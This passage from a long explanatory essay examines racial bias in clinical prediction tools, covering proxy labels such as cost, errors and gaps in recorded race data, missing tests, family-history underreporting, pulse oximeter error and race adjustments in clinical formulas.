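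Measurement theory distinguishes random errors from systematic ones, which tend in one direction. If costs scattered randomly around bH for everyone, d would be zero. A cost score would then be noisier than a health score but no less fair to Black patients. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that the usual advice to include every available input is sound in this case. Problems arise when the error is related to one of the model's inputs. The simplest example in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) is a linear regression in which the gap between a proxy and the truth varies with one of the inputs, so the prediction errors vary with it too.

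No label for health is free of error, so developers have to check in which direction a label errs for each group. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) cites Jacobs and Wallach for the view that measurement bias is inevitable, and adds that it matters most for discrimination when it skews the labels against a vulnerable group.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer raised the issue of mismeasured medical labels in 2017 and returned to it after the *Science* study. In *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (2021), they argue that algorithms trained on mismeasured proxies can reproduce racial bias and scale it up, and that this kind of bias is harder to detect than others. The algebra shows why. Developers normally check a model against the label they trained it on, and a cost model with a large health gap can look excellent on that check.

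### If the program exists to save money

A health system could reply that it never meant to measure need. Care management is expensive, and if the program exists to reduce spending, future spending seems the right thing to predict.

Obermeyer and colleagues concede that the manufacturer's choice to predict cost was reasonable, since the program's goal was at least partly to cut costs, and that it was normal practice. The Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used tools, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost. Nonprofit hospitals, universities and government agencies had built similar models.

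But a nurse can't necessarily reduce a high-cost patient's costs. Someone on an expensive cancer drug will need it with or without a weekly phone call. According to the team's review of the evidence, care management programs mainly prevent the sudden crises that put people in the hospital, while increasing spending on primary care and help at home. A health system that only wanted to save money would therefore do better to predict avoidable cost than total cost. In the retraining experiment, patients selected by predicted avoidable cost accounted for 21.5 percent of avoidable costs, compared with 18.7 percent for those selected by predicted total cost. The Black share of the selected group also rose from 14.1 to 21.0 percent.

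The financial argument supports some kind of cost label, but not the one the manufacturer chose. It also does not justify presenting the result as a measure of health need, which was the tool's stated purpose. A health system that openly ranked patients by likely savings would be making a different and more defensible claim, although Black patients might still lose places under that ranking.

### If doctors miss more illness in Black patients

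Chronic conditions make an imperfect label because a doctor has to diagnose them first. In a summary of research on medical labels, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute points out that a diagnosis depends partly on the clinician's judgment and on the availability and cost of tests. A physician wants to know which diagnosis a patient would get if everyone had timely and accurate testing, but the records contain only the diagnoses that patients actually got.

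In *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, for example, Coots, Linn and colleagues built a diabetes label from a national health survey that tested people's blood and asked whether a doctor had ever told them they had diabetes. A label based only on the question would miss undiagnosed cases and could make groups with poor access to care look healthier than they are.

Switching from a cost label to a health label removes the bias from unequal spending, even though the bias from missed diagnoses remains. Suppose doctors miss u more conditions in each Black patient than in a white patient with the same number on record. If a score is calibrated for recorded conditions, Black patients have u more true conditions than white patients at the same score. If it is calibrated for cost, they have d/b + u more, because the $1,801 gap compares patients with the same number of recorded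 conditions. If u is 0.3, the gap in the earlier example is 1.2 conditions with a cost label and 0.3 with a health label.

The objection is more serious for anyone who wants to show that a health label is fair. Mhasawade and colleagues treat chronic conditions as an unbiased measure of health, but this is an assumption. They acknowledge that their approach needs at least one unbiased proxy and that it is unclear how to find a biased one without it. *RISED* (2026), a framework for checking medical prediction models before deployment, sets three conditions for a measure of need used in an audit:

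- It must not be calculated from the training label or from the inputs used to build that label.
- A clinician must be able to defend it as a measure of need and not of how much care people use.
- It must come from outside the data that feed the model.

If no available measure meets all three criteria, *RISED* treats the audit as informative only, not as a pass or fail. By this standard, the condition counts in the 2019 study are a weak measure. They came from the medical record, but they depend on the same doctors' diagnoses as the claims codes. The blood pressure and HbA1c readings come closer to meeting the criteria, which is one reason the study is more convincing than it would be with the counts alone.

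### Need and benefit

Neither cost nor illness measures how much a person would gain from care management. Denise, who has two confirmed conditions and can't afford her pills, may gain much more than a patient with six conditions and an excellent specialist for each. Ranking patients by illness therefore rests on the same unproven assumption as the original tool, that those with the greatest needs will benefit the most.

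The 2019 study can't settle this because it didn't estimate anyone's benefit, but its laboratory results offer some indirect evidence. At the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure and blood sugar, which a nurse's calls and an extra appointment might bring under control. Total cost is probably not the better guide to benefit, though nobody has shown this for this program.

Coots and colleagues argue that developers should judge an algorithm by the outcomes of the decisions it leads to. They compared two models for deciding whom to screen for diabetes, one with race and one without. The model without race was badly miscalibrated for several groups. Yet adding race raised the total benefit of screening by only an estimated 0.2 percent, because 94 percent of people got the same recommendation from both models and most of the others were close to the threshold, where screening makes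 little difference. Large prediction errors may therefore do little harm. They probably do more harm in care management, because places are scarce and a new label changes a large part of the list, but confirming this would take a similar calculation.

Predicting benefit directly would not guarantee fairness either. Coots and colleagues describe a lung cancer model that estimates how many years of life a person would gain from screening. Black Americans have a lower average life expectancy, which researchers attribute to social conditions such as income. Such a model may therefore estimate fewer years gained for them and give them lower priority, for reasons unrelated to how well screening works.

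### Other definitions of fairness

Whether the tool was fair also depends on the definition of fairness. Black patients were overrepresented above the cutoff relative to their numbers, so the tool favored them if places should be divided in proportion to group size. It also largely met the standard of calibration for cost. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that no algorithm can satisfy every definition of fairness at once. They chose calibration for health because the tool's stated goal was to identify patients with complex health needs.

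Selecting the same proportion of each group is a poor standard when one group is sicker. Coots and colleagues illustrate this with a lung cancer risk model, for which the recommended screening threshold is 2 percent. In data from a national trial, 74 percent of Black participants and 62 percent of white participants had an estimated risk above that threshold. To screen 62 percent of both groups, doctors would have to raise the threshold for Black patients to about 2.6 percent and turn away people who could expect to benefit. Coots and colleagues accept that policymakers may want some parity between groups for its own sake when a treatment is scarce, but they think policymakers should defend that choice openly and not build it into the risk estimate.

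Another common standard, called equalized odds, requires a model to have the same error rates in each group. For example, among patients who truly need help, the model should miss the same share of Black and white patients. This may not protect against the bias in the 2019 study, because auditors often use the label to decide who truly needs help. If an auditor defines need as high cost, a very sick Black patient whose care cost little doesn't count as someone the model missed. *Understanding Algorithmic Discrimination in Health Economics Through the Lens of Measurement Errors* shows that enforcing equalized odds can increase discrimination when the outcome is mismeasured.

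## How race and ethnicity are recorded, and how often wrongly

An auditor who wants to compare Black and white patients with the same score needs to know each patient's race. This usually comes from one or two fields in the electronic health record, and those fields are often wrong or empty. Random errors make a racial gap look smaller than it is, while errors that depend on how sick a patient is can make it look smaller or larger.

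### How the field gets filled in

When Denise Carter first registered with her health system, a clerk was supposed to ask her race and ethnicity and pick her answers from a menu. *Assessing the accuracy of electronic health record gender identity and REaL data*, a study at a teaching hospital in central New York, notes that this works only if the clerk remembers to ask and is comfortable asking, and the patient is willing and able to answer. Otherwise the clerk may guess or leave the field empty. Cowden, Drake and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Race and Ethnicity Data in the Pediatric Electronic Health Record*, report that registration staff at their own hospital system, Children's Mercy in Kansas City, sometimes assumed a patient's identity to avoid an uncomfortable question. Hudson, van Staden and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning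 Health Systems*, say that clerks who judge by sight or ask in their own words undercount some groups, overcount others and choose "other" too often.

Typing mistakes are probably a small part of the problem. Azar, Moreno and colleagues (2012) analyzed an audit at a large outpatient organization in Northern California, where patients wrote down their own answers and staff entered them into the computer. The staff copied 92 to 97 percent of the answers correctly, depending on the question.

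Menu design also causes errors. Children's Mercy had a "Race" field, an "Ethnicity" field whose only option was Hispanic, and a "Nationality" field that meant ethnic background, not citizenship. Staff and families found the names confusing, and staff didn't always ask about "Nationality" because that field was optional.

Databases often record only one race for people who report several. Recruits to the US military can tick more than one race on their entry form, but the database variables that researchers commonly use hold only one. In *Statistical Accuracy of Administratively Recorded Race/Ethnicity in the Military Health System*, McAdam, Richard and colleagues (2025) looked up the records of service members and retirees who described themselves as both white and Black. The database listed 41 percent as Black, 32 percent as "other" and 15 percent as white.

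A person's recorded race can also come from someone else's record. The form that enrolls a service member's spouse or child in the military's health coverage has no question about race, and the enrollment system may fill in the service member's race. In its guide to the data, the military tells researchers not to assume that the spouse or child is the same race as the service member.

### The federal categories

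Many hospitals' menus for race and ethnicity follow Statistical Policy Directive No. 15, in which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, sets the racial and ethnic categories for federal data. OMB first issued the directive in 1977, largely because agencies needed such data to enforce civil rights laws, and revised it in 1997. The 1997 version had one question on whether a person was Hispanic or Latino and another on race, with five categories. Many Hispanic people didn't identify with any of the five.

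OMB (2024) replaced the separate questions on race and ethnicity with one question, which offers seven categories: White, Black or African American, Asian, Hispanic or Latino, American Indian or Alaska Native, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, and Middle Eastern or North African. Middle Eastern or North African was previously part of the White category. People can choose as many categories as apply, and "Hispanic or Latino" alone now counts as a complete answer. Agencies must normally also collect finer detail, such as Haitian or Nigerian.

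The evidence for the change included a 2015 Census Bureau test of 1.2 million housing units. Some commenters objected that many Afro-Latinos would tick only "Hispanic or Latino" and so not be counted as Black. OMB adopted the single question anyway and listed the problem as a topic for further research.

The directive makes self-report the preferred method. Where that isn't possible, it allows an answer from someone who knows the person, a match to existing records, or an observer's best judgment. Agencies that run statistical surveys must record which method they used and how they filled in missing answers. For administrative data, this is required only when feasible. This information would be very useful to an auditor working with hospital records, because a value that Denise gave and one that a clerk guessed look identical in the table.

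The 2024 revision is still in force, but OMB has postponed its deadlines. OMB (2025) moved the date by which existing federal data collections must comply from March to September 2029. Agencies originally had to submit their plans by September 2025, but OMB (2026) extended that deadline for a second time, to March 28, 2027.

Hospitals may take longer. The directive binds federal agencies and doesn't require anyone to collect race data. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, does require them to collect it but, as Hudson and colleagues note, only encourages them to use OMB's categories.

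### How often the record is wrong

To measure accuracy, researchers ask patients or their parents about race and compare the answers with the record. *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems* (Freed, Bogan and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest gap in accuracy between hospitals. Parents of 4,333 children at three Michigan health systems filled in a form with the same options as their system's record. One system had 6 racial categories, another 17 and the third 49. The parents' answers on race matched the record exactly for 41 to 78 percent of children, depending on the system.

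The 41 percent figure overstates the problem for most research. An exact match required every box to agree, so a child whose parent ticked "Black" and "White" counted as an error if the record listed only "Black". When the team assigned each multiracial child to one minority group and merged the categories into five or six, which is closer to what analysts do, the match rates rose to between 79 and 88 percent. Race was missing from 2 to 10 percent of records.

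When the records listed a child as Black, the parent agreed at least 97 percent of the time. But of the 1,464 children whose parents identified them as Black in the three systems, the records listed only 1,276 that way. Of the other 188, 53 were listed as white, and 131 were listed as "other" or had no race on file. Dropping those 131 children from an analysis removes part of the Black sample, and counting everyone without a recorded minority race as white, as the 2019 study did, puts some of them in the wrong group.

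Match rates for ethnicity in the Michigan study ranged from 65 to 95 percent. The lowest rate is partly due to missing answers, because 241 of the 1,202 parents at that system left the ethnicity question blank. Among the 868 children with both a parent's answer and a recorded ethnicity, 85 percent matched. Even so, only 67 of the 203 children whose parents called them Hispanic were recorded as Hispanic at that system.

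Cowden and colleagues ran a similar comparison in Kansas City for 561 patients, with surveyors reading the questions aloud. About three quarters of the records agreed with the survey (the article gives both 74.6 and 76.8 percent). Most of the disagreements involved patients of more than one race or ethnicity. Families reported more than one for 27 percent of the sample, while the hospital recorded more than one for 12 percent. Families identified 42 patients as American Indian or Alaska Native, always along with another identity, and the hospital had recorded 6. Part of the difference arose because the surveyors asked more thoroughly, including whether any other words described the child's heritage.

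The military study covered 6,009 people who had joined a research project on COVID-19. Among service members and retirees, the database was fairly accurate for the largest groups, correctly listing 93 percent of white and 90 percent of Black participants, but it correctly listed only 62 percent of American Indians and Alaska Natives. These figures overstate the database's accuracy because McAdam and colleagues left out everyone who reported more than one race. For spouses, children and other dependents, about 63 percent of the race entries were missing.

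Klinger and colleagues' *Accuracy of race, ethnicity, and language preference in an electronic health record* (2015) compared records with patients' own reports for 569 people at 13 primary care clinics. According to Hudson and colleagues' summary of the results, 70.9 percent of Black patients were recorded as Black (the sensitivity), and 98.8 percent of other patients were not recorded as Black (the specificity). The participants were minority and low-income smokers, so the figures may not hold for other patients.

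| Study | Sensitivity, Black patients | Sensitivity, Hispanic patients |
|---|---|---|
| Klinger and colleagues | 70.9% | 83.8% |
| Freed and colleagues, three systems | 71% to 91% | 33% to 81% |
| Cowden and colleagues, alone or with another identity | 91.0% | 91.8% |
| McAdam and colleagues, service members and retirees | 90% | 80% |
| McAdam and colleagues, dependents | 55% | 13% |

None of these studies had a perfect standard to compare against. In Kansas City, caregivers reported a different race or ethnicity for 18 of 96 teenagers than the teenagers reported themselves. Hudson and colleagues cite surveys that asked the same adults about their race or ethnicity several years apart. About 4 percent of those who first identified as white or Black changed their answer, compared with about 20 percent of Hispanic respondents and 52 percent of those who had reported mixed race. Comparisons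 between Black and white patients are therefore more reliable than most others.

Self-report may not be the right standard for every question. In a study of discrimination by doctors, a clerk's guess at a patient's race might be more useful than the patient's own answer, because a doctor who discriminates is reacting to how the patient looks. But the researcher would need to know which entries were guesses.

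### What the errors do to a measured gap

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients, of whom 1,200 are Black and 8,800 are white. In a year, 20 percent of the Black patients and 10 percent of the white patients have a bad outcome, such as an emergency admission, so the true gap is 10 percentage points. Suppose also that the hospital's records have the accuracy that Klinger and colleagues found.

With a sensitivity of 70.9 percent, the records list 851 of the 1,200 Black patients as Black and 349 as white. With a specificity of 98.8 percent, they list 106 of the 8,800 white patients as Black.

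| | Actually Black | Actually white | Bad outcomes | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded as Black | 851 | 106 | 181 | 18.9% |
| Recorded as white | 349 | 8,694 | 939 | 10.4% |

The measured gap is 8.5 points. In general,

measured gap = true gap × (p + q − 1),

where p is the share of patients recorded as Black who are Black, here 0.890, and q is the share of patients recorded as white who are white, here 0.961.

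In this example, the imperfect specificity distorts the rates more than the low sensitivity does, even though specificity is high. The 349 Black patients recorded as white barely change the rate of the white group, which is 25 times their number. The 106 white patients recorded as Black make up 11 percent of that group and lower its rate by more than a percentage point.

Recording errors shrink measured gaps most for small groups. If only 2 percent of patients belonged to the group and the error rates stayed the same, almost half of the people recorded in it would be there by mistake, and a true gap of 10 points would appear as 5.4 points.

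Errors in recorded race also shrink the differences measured in an audit of a risk score. If Black patients truly have one more chronic condition than white patients with the same score, an audit using records this inaccurate would show a difference of somewhat less than one.

All of this assumes that errors in the race field are unrelated to the outcome. They might well be related, because sicker patients visit more often, which gives staff more chances to correct a wrong entry. If the records correctly list 90 percent of Black patients with the bad outcome as Black, but only 66 percent of those without it, overall sensitivity is still 70.9 percent, but the measured gap is now 13.8 points, well above the true gap.

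The opposite could happen if many patients with the bad outcome first arrive by ambulance and a clerk guesses their race. If the records correctly list only half of the Black patients with the bad outcome and 76 percent of other Black patients, overall sensitivity is again 70.9 percent, but the measured gap falls to 2.7 points. A hospital that knows only its overall error rate can't tell which case applies. It would have to check accuracy separately for patients with and without the outcome.

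### Missing values and guesses from names

Analysts most often drop patients whose race is missing. This only makes the sample smaller if entries are missing at random, but entries often aren't. In one of the Michigan systems, race was missing from the records of 22 percent of children whose parents identified them as Asian, compared with 9 percent of those whose parents identified them as white.

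Missing race data distort a comparison of averages when patients with missing entries differ in health from others of the same race, not merely when entries are missing more often for one race than another. Suppose the same hospital has no wrong entries, but race is missing for a quarter of the Black patients who had the bad outcome and for nobody else. Dropping those 60 people leaves 180 bad outcomes among 1,140 Black patients, or 15.8 percent, and the gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to 5.8. McAdam and colleagues cite a study of coronavirus infections in which accounting for missing race data widened most of the differences between minority groups and white people.

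The alternative is to impute race, meaning to estimate it from other information. A common method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, uses a patient's surname and address:

P(Black | name, area) = P(Black | name) × P(area | Black) ÷ the same product summed over all groups.

Suppose that 40 percent of people named Carter are Black and 60 percent are white, and that a Black American is four times as likely as a white American to live in Denise Carter's neighborhood (these figures are invented). The odds that she is Black are then 40 × 4 to 60 × 1, or a probability of 73 percent. The method assumes that surname and neighborhood are unrelated within each racial group.

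An auditor can use this number in two ways. The first is to set a cutoff, say 50 percent, and count Denise as Black. Cutoffs work best in segregated neighborhoods and tend to misclassify Black patients who live in mostly white ones. If those patients also have better access to care, the errors are related to health, which has the consequences described above.

The other way is to count her as 0.73 of a Black patient and 0.27 of a white one. This uses more of the information, but it assigns every Carter in the neighborhood to the two groups in the same proportions. If Black Carters there get worse care than white Carters, the estimate will not show the difference.

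Surnames distinguish Hispanic patients better than Black ones. *Enhanced identification of hispanic ethnicity* (Ochoa, 2023) describes a method that uses surname and country of birth to fill gaps in veterans' records, tested against the veterans' own survey answers. Imputation is not always feasible, though. McAdam and colleagues considered it infeasible either to impute values or to drop records because 63 percent of dependents' entries were missing.

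### Whether to collect race at all

Some people think institutions should stop asking about race and ethnicity because they worry about distrust and misuse. Hudson and colleagues cite a concern that patients may feel such questions undermine a caring relationship, and say that the threat of deportation, for example, could change people's answers. Anyone with access to a race field can also sort patients by it, whatever the hospital's reason for collecting it. OMB's directive bars using its categories to decide who is eligible for federal programs, but leaves many other uses open.

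Clinicians may also treat race as a biological trait. OMB calls its categories sociopolitical constructs and says they are not an attempt to define race biologically or genetically. The race field in Denise's chart has no such caveat beside it, and because it sits near her weight and blood pressure, it can easily look like another fact about her body.

These are good reasons to explain the question to patients, let them decline and restrict who sees the answers, but weaker reasons not to ask. The tool in the 2019 study was biased even though it never used race, and Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias only because the hospital had recorded its patients' race. A hospital can keep race out of its scoring model and still hold it in a separate file for audits. The objections are stronger against a hospital that collects the data but never runs an audit, because its patients bear the risks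 without any benefit.

The dispute now extends to the census. *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026), a rule the Census Bureau proposed in September, would remove questions about race and ethnicity from the 2030 census. The Bureau argues that the count should be "colorblind" and that race is immaterial to its constitutional purpose of dividing House seats among the states. It also expects more people to respond if the form is shorter, according to *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline* (Contreras, 2026).

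Health researchers need the census because calculating a disease rate requires a count of the population as well as a count of the sick. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Public Health Cost of Eliminating Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) gives the example of heart disease, which killed around 85,000 Black and 520,000 white Americans in 2023. Researchers need the size of each group to calculate that the death rate is 21 percent higher for Black Americans. Without census data on race, imputation would also be less accurate, because the figures it uses on surnames and neighborhoods come largely from the census.

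Hands Off Our Census (2026), a campaign against the proposal, counted 149,928 comments submitted before the November 2 deadline. The Bureau must send Congress the topics for the 2030 census by April 1, 2027.

Contreras reports that after the change, the American Community Survey, which goes to a sample of households, could still ask about race, and the Bureau could take race from existing government records. Critics reply that officials would then decide a person's race instead of the person. The Bureau hasn't explained how it would produce detailed counts this way. The military's experience with dependents suggests that records could leave many gaps. Its enrollment form didn't ask about race, and existing records supplied an answer for little more than a third of dependents.

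## What unequal care leaves out of the record

Even if a hospital recorded every patient's race correctly, its records could still mislead a model about which patients are sick. A chart can accurately list every test, visit and prescription and still give a false picture of a patient who received too few of them. If Denise Carter's doctor had been in a hurry last March and skipped the blood test, her record would contain no mistakes, but it would also contain nothing about her kidneys.

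In the 2019 study, the claims accurately recorded spending that was itself unequal. This problem is easy to confuse with faulty record-keeping. *Moving beyond the empty cell* (El Mir, de Sousa and colleagues, 2026), a review of how gaps and errors in health data arise, cites the study as a case where under-reported data made past spending look low, but nothing in the study suggests that the spending figures were incomplete.

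### Tests that nobody ordered

Many illnesses appear in a dataset only after a test. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 Black patients and 200 of 1,000 white patients have diabetes. Doctors test and diagnose 120 of the Black patients who have it and 160 of the white patients who have it, and no one without diabetes is recorded as having it. The recorded rate is then 12 percent among Black patients and 16 percent among white patients, although the true rate is 20 percent in both groups.

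If a developer uses the code as a label, the model learns to associate the features that distinguish Black patients in the data with less diabetes, and its predictions for them are too low. Using the code as an input causes a different error. Among patients without the code, 80 of 880 Black patients (9.1 percent) and 40 of 840 white patients (4.8 percent) have undiagnosed diabetes. A model whose only input is the code will assign all of them the average risk, 7.0 percent, which is too low for the Black patients and too high for the white patients.

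But doctors don't always test minority patients less. El Mir and colleagues describe an analysis of almost 25,000 intensive care patients in MIMIC-IV, a research dataset from a Boston hospital. The analysis found that, after adjustment for severity and other illnesses, staff measured Black patients' blood sugar 6 percent more often than white patients', and Hispanic patients' 11 percent more often. They also measured it 8 percent more often in English speakers than in patients who spoke other languages, possibly because English speakers find it easier to speak up. All three confidence intervals start at 1 percent, so the true differences could be very small.

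Extra tests can also distort a prediction. Sicker patients usually get more tests, so a model may link more tests to higher risk and overstate the risk of patients whom staff test often for other reasons. Frequent testing also catches more episodes of low blood sugar. If the label is "at least one low reading", patients with the same true blood sugar can get different labels depending on how often a nurse checked. The error is reversed for patients who don't speak English, who look more stable than they are.

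Some patients are missing from the data altogether. Black Americans whose hearts stop outside a hospital are less likely to have a bystander resuscitate them and to reach a hospital, according to El Mir and colleagues. A dataset of hospital admissions leaves out people who died before they arrived, and nothing in it indicates that they are missing.

### Filling the gaps

Statisticians distinguish three kinds of missing data. Let V be a test's value, X everything else on record, and M a variable that equals 1 when V is missing.

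- Data are missing completely at random if M has nothing to do with X or V, as when a laboratory drops a tray of samples.
- Data are missing at random if M depends only on X. A clinic that tests everyone over 60 and half of its younger patients would produce this pattern, provided that it picks the half by lot and records everyone's age.
- Data are missing not at random if M depends on V even among patients with the same X. This happens if the people with the highest blood sugar are the ones who can't get time off for the test.

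In symbols, P(M = 1 | X, V) = P(M = 1 | X) in the second case but not in the third. The dataset alone isn't enough to tell the two cases apart, because that would require the missing values.

The simplest repair is to fill each gap with the average of the recorded values. If a share m of a group is untested, the tested patients average T and the untested ones average U, the true average for the group is (1 − m)T + mU. After filling, it is T. The error is therefore

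T − [(1 − m)T + mU] = m(T − U).

Suppose that in both groups, HbA1c averages 6.0 among tested patients and 7.0 among untested ones, and that doctors fail to test 30 percent of Black patients and 10 percent of white patients. The true averages are then 6.3 for Black patients and 6.1 for white patients. Filling in the missing results with the tested average of 6.0 erases this difference and makes untested patients look one point healthier, on average, than they are.

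If the developer instead treats "not tested" as "healthy" and enters a normal value of 5.4 for everyone without a test, the error per untested patient in this example grows from 1.0 to 1.6 points. The assumption is sometimes reasonable, because doctors often skip a test when they see no reason for it. But it fails for anyone who went untested because of cost, distance or an inattentive doctor, and the missing value looks the same in either case.

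More elaborate methods estimate the missing value from tested patients with similar records. They work well only when data are missing at random, meaning that tested and untested patients don't differ in ways the records fail to capture. El Mir and colleagues argue that health data are "essentially never" missing at random. That claim seems too strong for a hospital with a fixed testing schedule, but it is a sensible starting assumption for tests that doctors order at their discretion.

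A developer can also add a column recording whether the patient had the test, so that the model can learn that untested patients have a different risk. Whether this helps depends on the label. If the label is death, and the data include deaths outside the hospital, the model may learn that untested patients are at high risk. If the label is a diagnosis, the model will probably learn that they are at low risk, because nobody diagnosed them.

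When patients leave intensive care against medical advice, the hospital stops recording their vital signs and laboratory results. In Australia, Indigenous patients are almost four times as likely as others to leave this way. El Mir and colleagues cite an estimate that patients who leave early have a 46 percent higher death rate over eight years, with a confidence interval of 1 to 110 percent. A model that filled in the missing days with the readings of patients who stayed would probably make those who left look healthier than they were. To correct the figures, researchers need information that the records don't contain, for instance from following up the patients who left or testing a random sample of patients who weren't tested.

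### Incomplete family histories

Some doctors don't ask patients about cancer in the family, and those who do may get a wrong answer or none. Earlier studies found that white patients' family histories of cancer were better known and documented. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, examined how this difference affects a model that predicts colorectal cancer, and whether adding race as an input helps.

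The data came from the Southern Community Cohort Study, which enrolled people in twelve southeastern states between 2002 and 2009, mostly through community health centers. The sample included 53,805 Black and 24,031 white adults aged 40 to 74 who had never had colorectal cancer. At enrollment, participants answered survey questions about cancer in their parents, brothers and sisters. Because these answers didn't come from doctors' notes, they reflect what participants knew and reported but not how carefully a doctor had asked.

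Black participants were less likely than white participants to have a known family history of colorectal cancer (5.9 versus 8.4 percent) and more likely to answer "don't know" (7.2 versus 4.4 percent). Yet they developed the disease slightly more often over the next ten years (1.5 versus 1.3 percent). In the main analysis, the researchers counted "don't know" as no known history. Medical datasets often do the same by treating a blank field as a "no".

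Zink and colleagues then built two models of ten-year cancer risk, one race-blind and one race-adjusted. Both used age, sex, family history, past screening and habits such as smoking. The race-adjusted model also included whether the participant was Black, and an interaction term that let the weight of family history differ between the two groups. The table gives the odds of cancer for people who are alike on the other inputs, relative to the lowest-risk group in each model (1.00). The last figure is the product of the published odds ratios.

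| Model and group | No known family history | Known family history |
|---|---|---|
| Race-blind, everyone | 1.00 | 1.26 |
| Race-adjusted, white participants | 1.00 | 1.80 |
| Race-adjusted, Black participants | 1.38 | 1.40 |

A known family history was associated with 80 percent higher odds of cancer among white participants and almost no increase among Black participants. The race-blind model used a single odds ratio of 1.26, which matched neither group. It predicted too little cancer among Black participants and too much among white participants. The race-adjusted model was better calibrated for both.

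Adjusting for race barely changed how well the model ranked people. Researchers often measure this with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen person who got cancer had a higher score than one who did not. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5. On participants held back for testing, the AUC rose from 0.606 to 0.613 overall and from 0.608 to 0.611 among Black participants. But the adjustment greatly changed who counted as high-risk. Black participants made up 66.1 percent of the top half of scores under the race-blind model and 74.4 percent under the adjusted one. If doctors offered screening to the top half, the race-blind model would exclude some Black patients whom the adjusted model would include.

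It is less certain how much of this shift corrects for bad data. Fewer than 7 percent of participants reported a family history, so the shift in the top half must come mainly from the higher odds (1.38) that the model gives every Black participant without one. Zink and colleagues attribute those odds to several causes, including unequal screening, access to care and environment.

Underreporting also can't easily explain why family history did not predict risk among Black participants. Suppose that 15 percent of them actually had a family history, about two and a half times the share who reported one, and that having one multiplies risk by 1.8. People with an unreported history would then make up about 10 percent of the "no known history" group and raise its risk by only 8 percent. Those who reported a history would still have about 1.7 times the risk of those who didn't, far above the 1.02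 in the model. False reports of a family history would lower this ratio more than missing ones. If half of the reported histories were also mistaken, perhaps because a relative had some other cancer, the ratio would drop to about 1.3, just inside the confidence interval for Black participants (0.75 to 1.34).

The researchers repeated the analysis with "don't know" as a separate category, with other definitions of the outcome, and with income, education and insurance as extra inputs. Family history remained more predictive for white participants each time. The researchers conclude that underreporting was "an important and robust contributor". The results support a weaker conclusion, that recorded family history predicts risk less well for Black participants, probably in part because of underreporting.

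The weaker conclusion may be enough for a developer, because the adjustment fits the recorded data regardless of why they are unreliable. But the adjustment can still make the prediction wrong for an individual. Suppose Denise is Black and knows that her father had colorectal cancer. The race-adjusted model gives her answer almost no weight because other people's answers were unreliable, so it predicts lower odds for her than for a white woman with the same history.

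### Oxygen readings and skin tone

A record can look complete even when its pulse oximeter readings are wrong. The device clips onto a patient's finger and estimates blood oxygen from the light that passes through, so dark skin pigment can distort the reading. El Mir and colleagues report that readings are much less accurate in patients with heavily pigmented skin, and that falsely high readings have led to undertreatment and worse outcomes.

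Suppose a patient's true oxygen saturation is 88 percent, but the oximeter reads 93. Doctors call this hidden hypoxemia, low blood oxygen that the oximeter misses. If a hospital's risk score adds points only for readings below 92, this patient gets none, and the predicted risk is too low. A blood sample from an artery would reveal the problem, but staff have less reason to take one when the reading looks acceptable.

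The error can also affect the label. If a developer defines "needed oxygen" as a reading below 90, or as having received oxygen, the patient is labeled as not having needed it. The low prediction then looks correct, and an audit against that label wouldn't detect the error. Later death is a safer label because it doesn't depend on the device.

*Inherent Bias in Electronic Health Records*, a 2024 review of 116 empirical studies by Perets, Stagno and colleagues, cites research in which patients with hidden hypoxemia had more additional illnesses than those without it. Some of their worse outcomes may therefore have had causes other than the hypoxemia.

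The oximeter's error depends on skin tone, which hospitals rarely record and which varies a great deal among people who call themselves Black. A developer could add race to the model so that a reading of 93 leads to a different prediction for Black patients, but this would correct the error only roughly. A more accurate oximeter would improve both the patient's care at the bedside and the model's predictions.

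### The wording of clinical notes

Denise takes her pills every other day to make them last. One doctor might write that she is "noncompliant with medication" and another that she cannot afford it. Both notes are true, but a care manager could learn only from the second that she needs help paying for her pills.

Word choice in a chart used to matter mainly to the next person who read it. Developers can now give the notes to a language model, which turns the text into a prediction or into inputs for another model. The effect of a word then depends on what the model is trained to predict. If patients described as noncompliant often end up in the hospital, the word will raise their predicted risk of admission. If the model instead predicts whether doctors refer patients to a program, and doctors refer fewer patients they describe this way, the word will lower the score. If doctors use the word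 more readily for Black patients than for white patients who behave the same way, the admission model will overstate Black patients' risk and the referral model will make them look less suitable for the program. The word would stay in the notes even if developers deleted the race field.

The size of this effect is harder to judge than that of the effects above. Perets and colleagues found that research on bias in health records focuses heavily on missing, incomplete or badly labeled data, and that evidence on other sources, such as clinicians' unconscious bias, is scarcer or anecdotal. They also excluded 45 papers that reported differences between groups of patients without evidence that bias had caused them. The same caution applies to notes, since if "noncompliant" appears more often in Black patients' charts, doctors may be judging them more harshly, more of those patients may be unable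 to afford their pills, or both.

### The campaign to remove race from clinical formulas

Zink and colleagues found a use for race as an input at a time when much of American medicine was removing it. *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), a brief from the health policy research organization KFF, reports that a growing number of specialties and institutions have moved away from race-based tools.

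The kidney formula is the best-known case. Doctors estimate how well the kidneys filter blood from the level of creatinine, a waste product that muscles make. A low estimate, or eGFR, means poor function. Older equations raised the eGFR of Black patients by about 16 percent, based on the conjecture that they had more muscle. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, a 2025 review, describes how this delayed diagnoses and eligibility for transplants. In the United States, adults can start to build up waiting time for a kidney when their eGFR falls to 20. A Black patient with an unadjusted eGFR of 18 would qualify, but the adjustment raised it to 20.9, above the cutoff.

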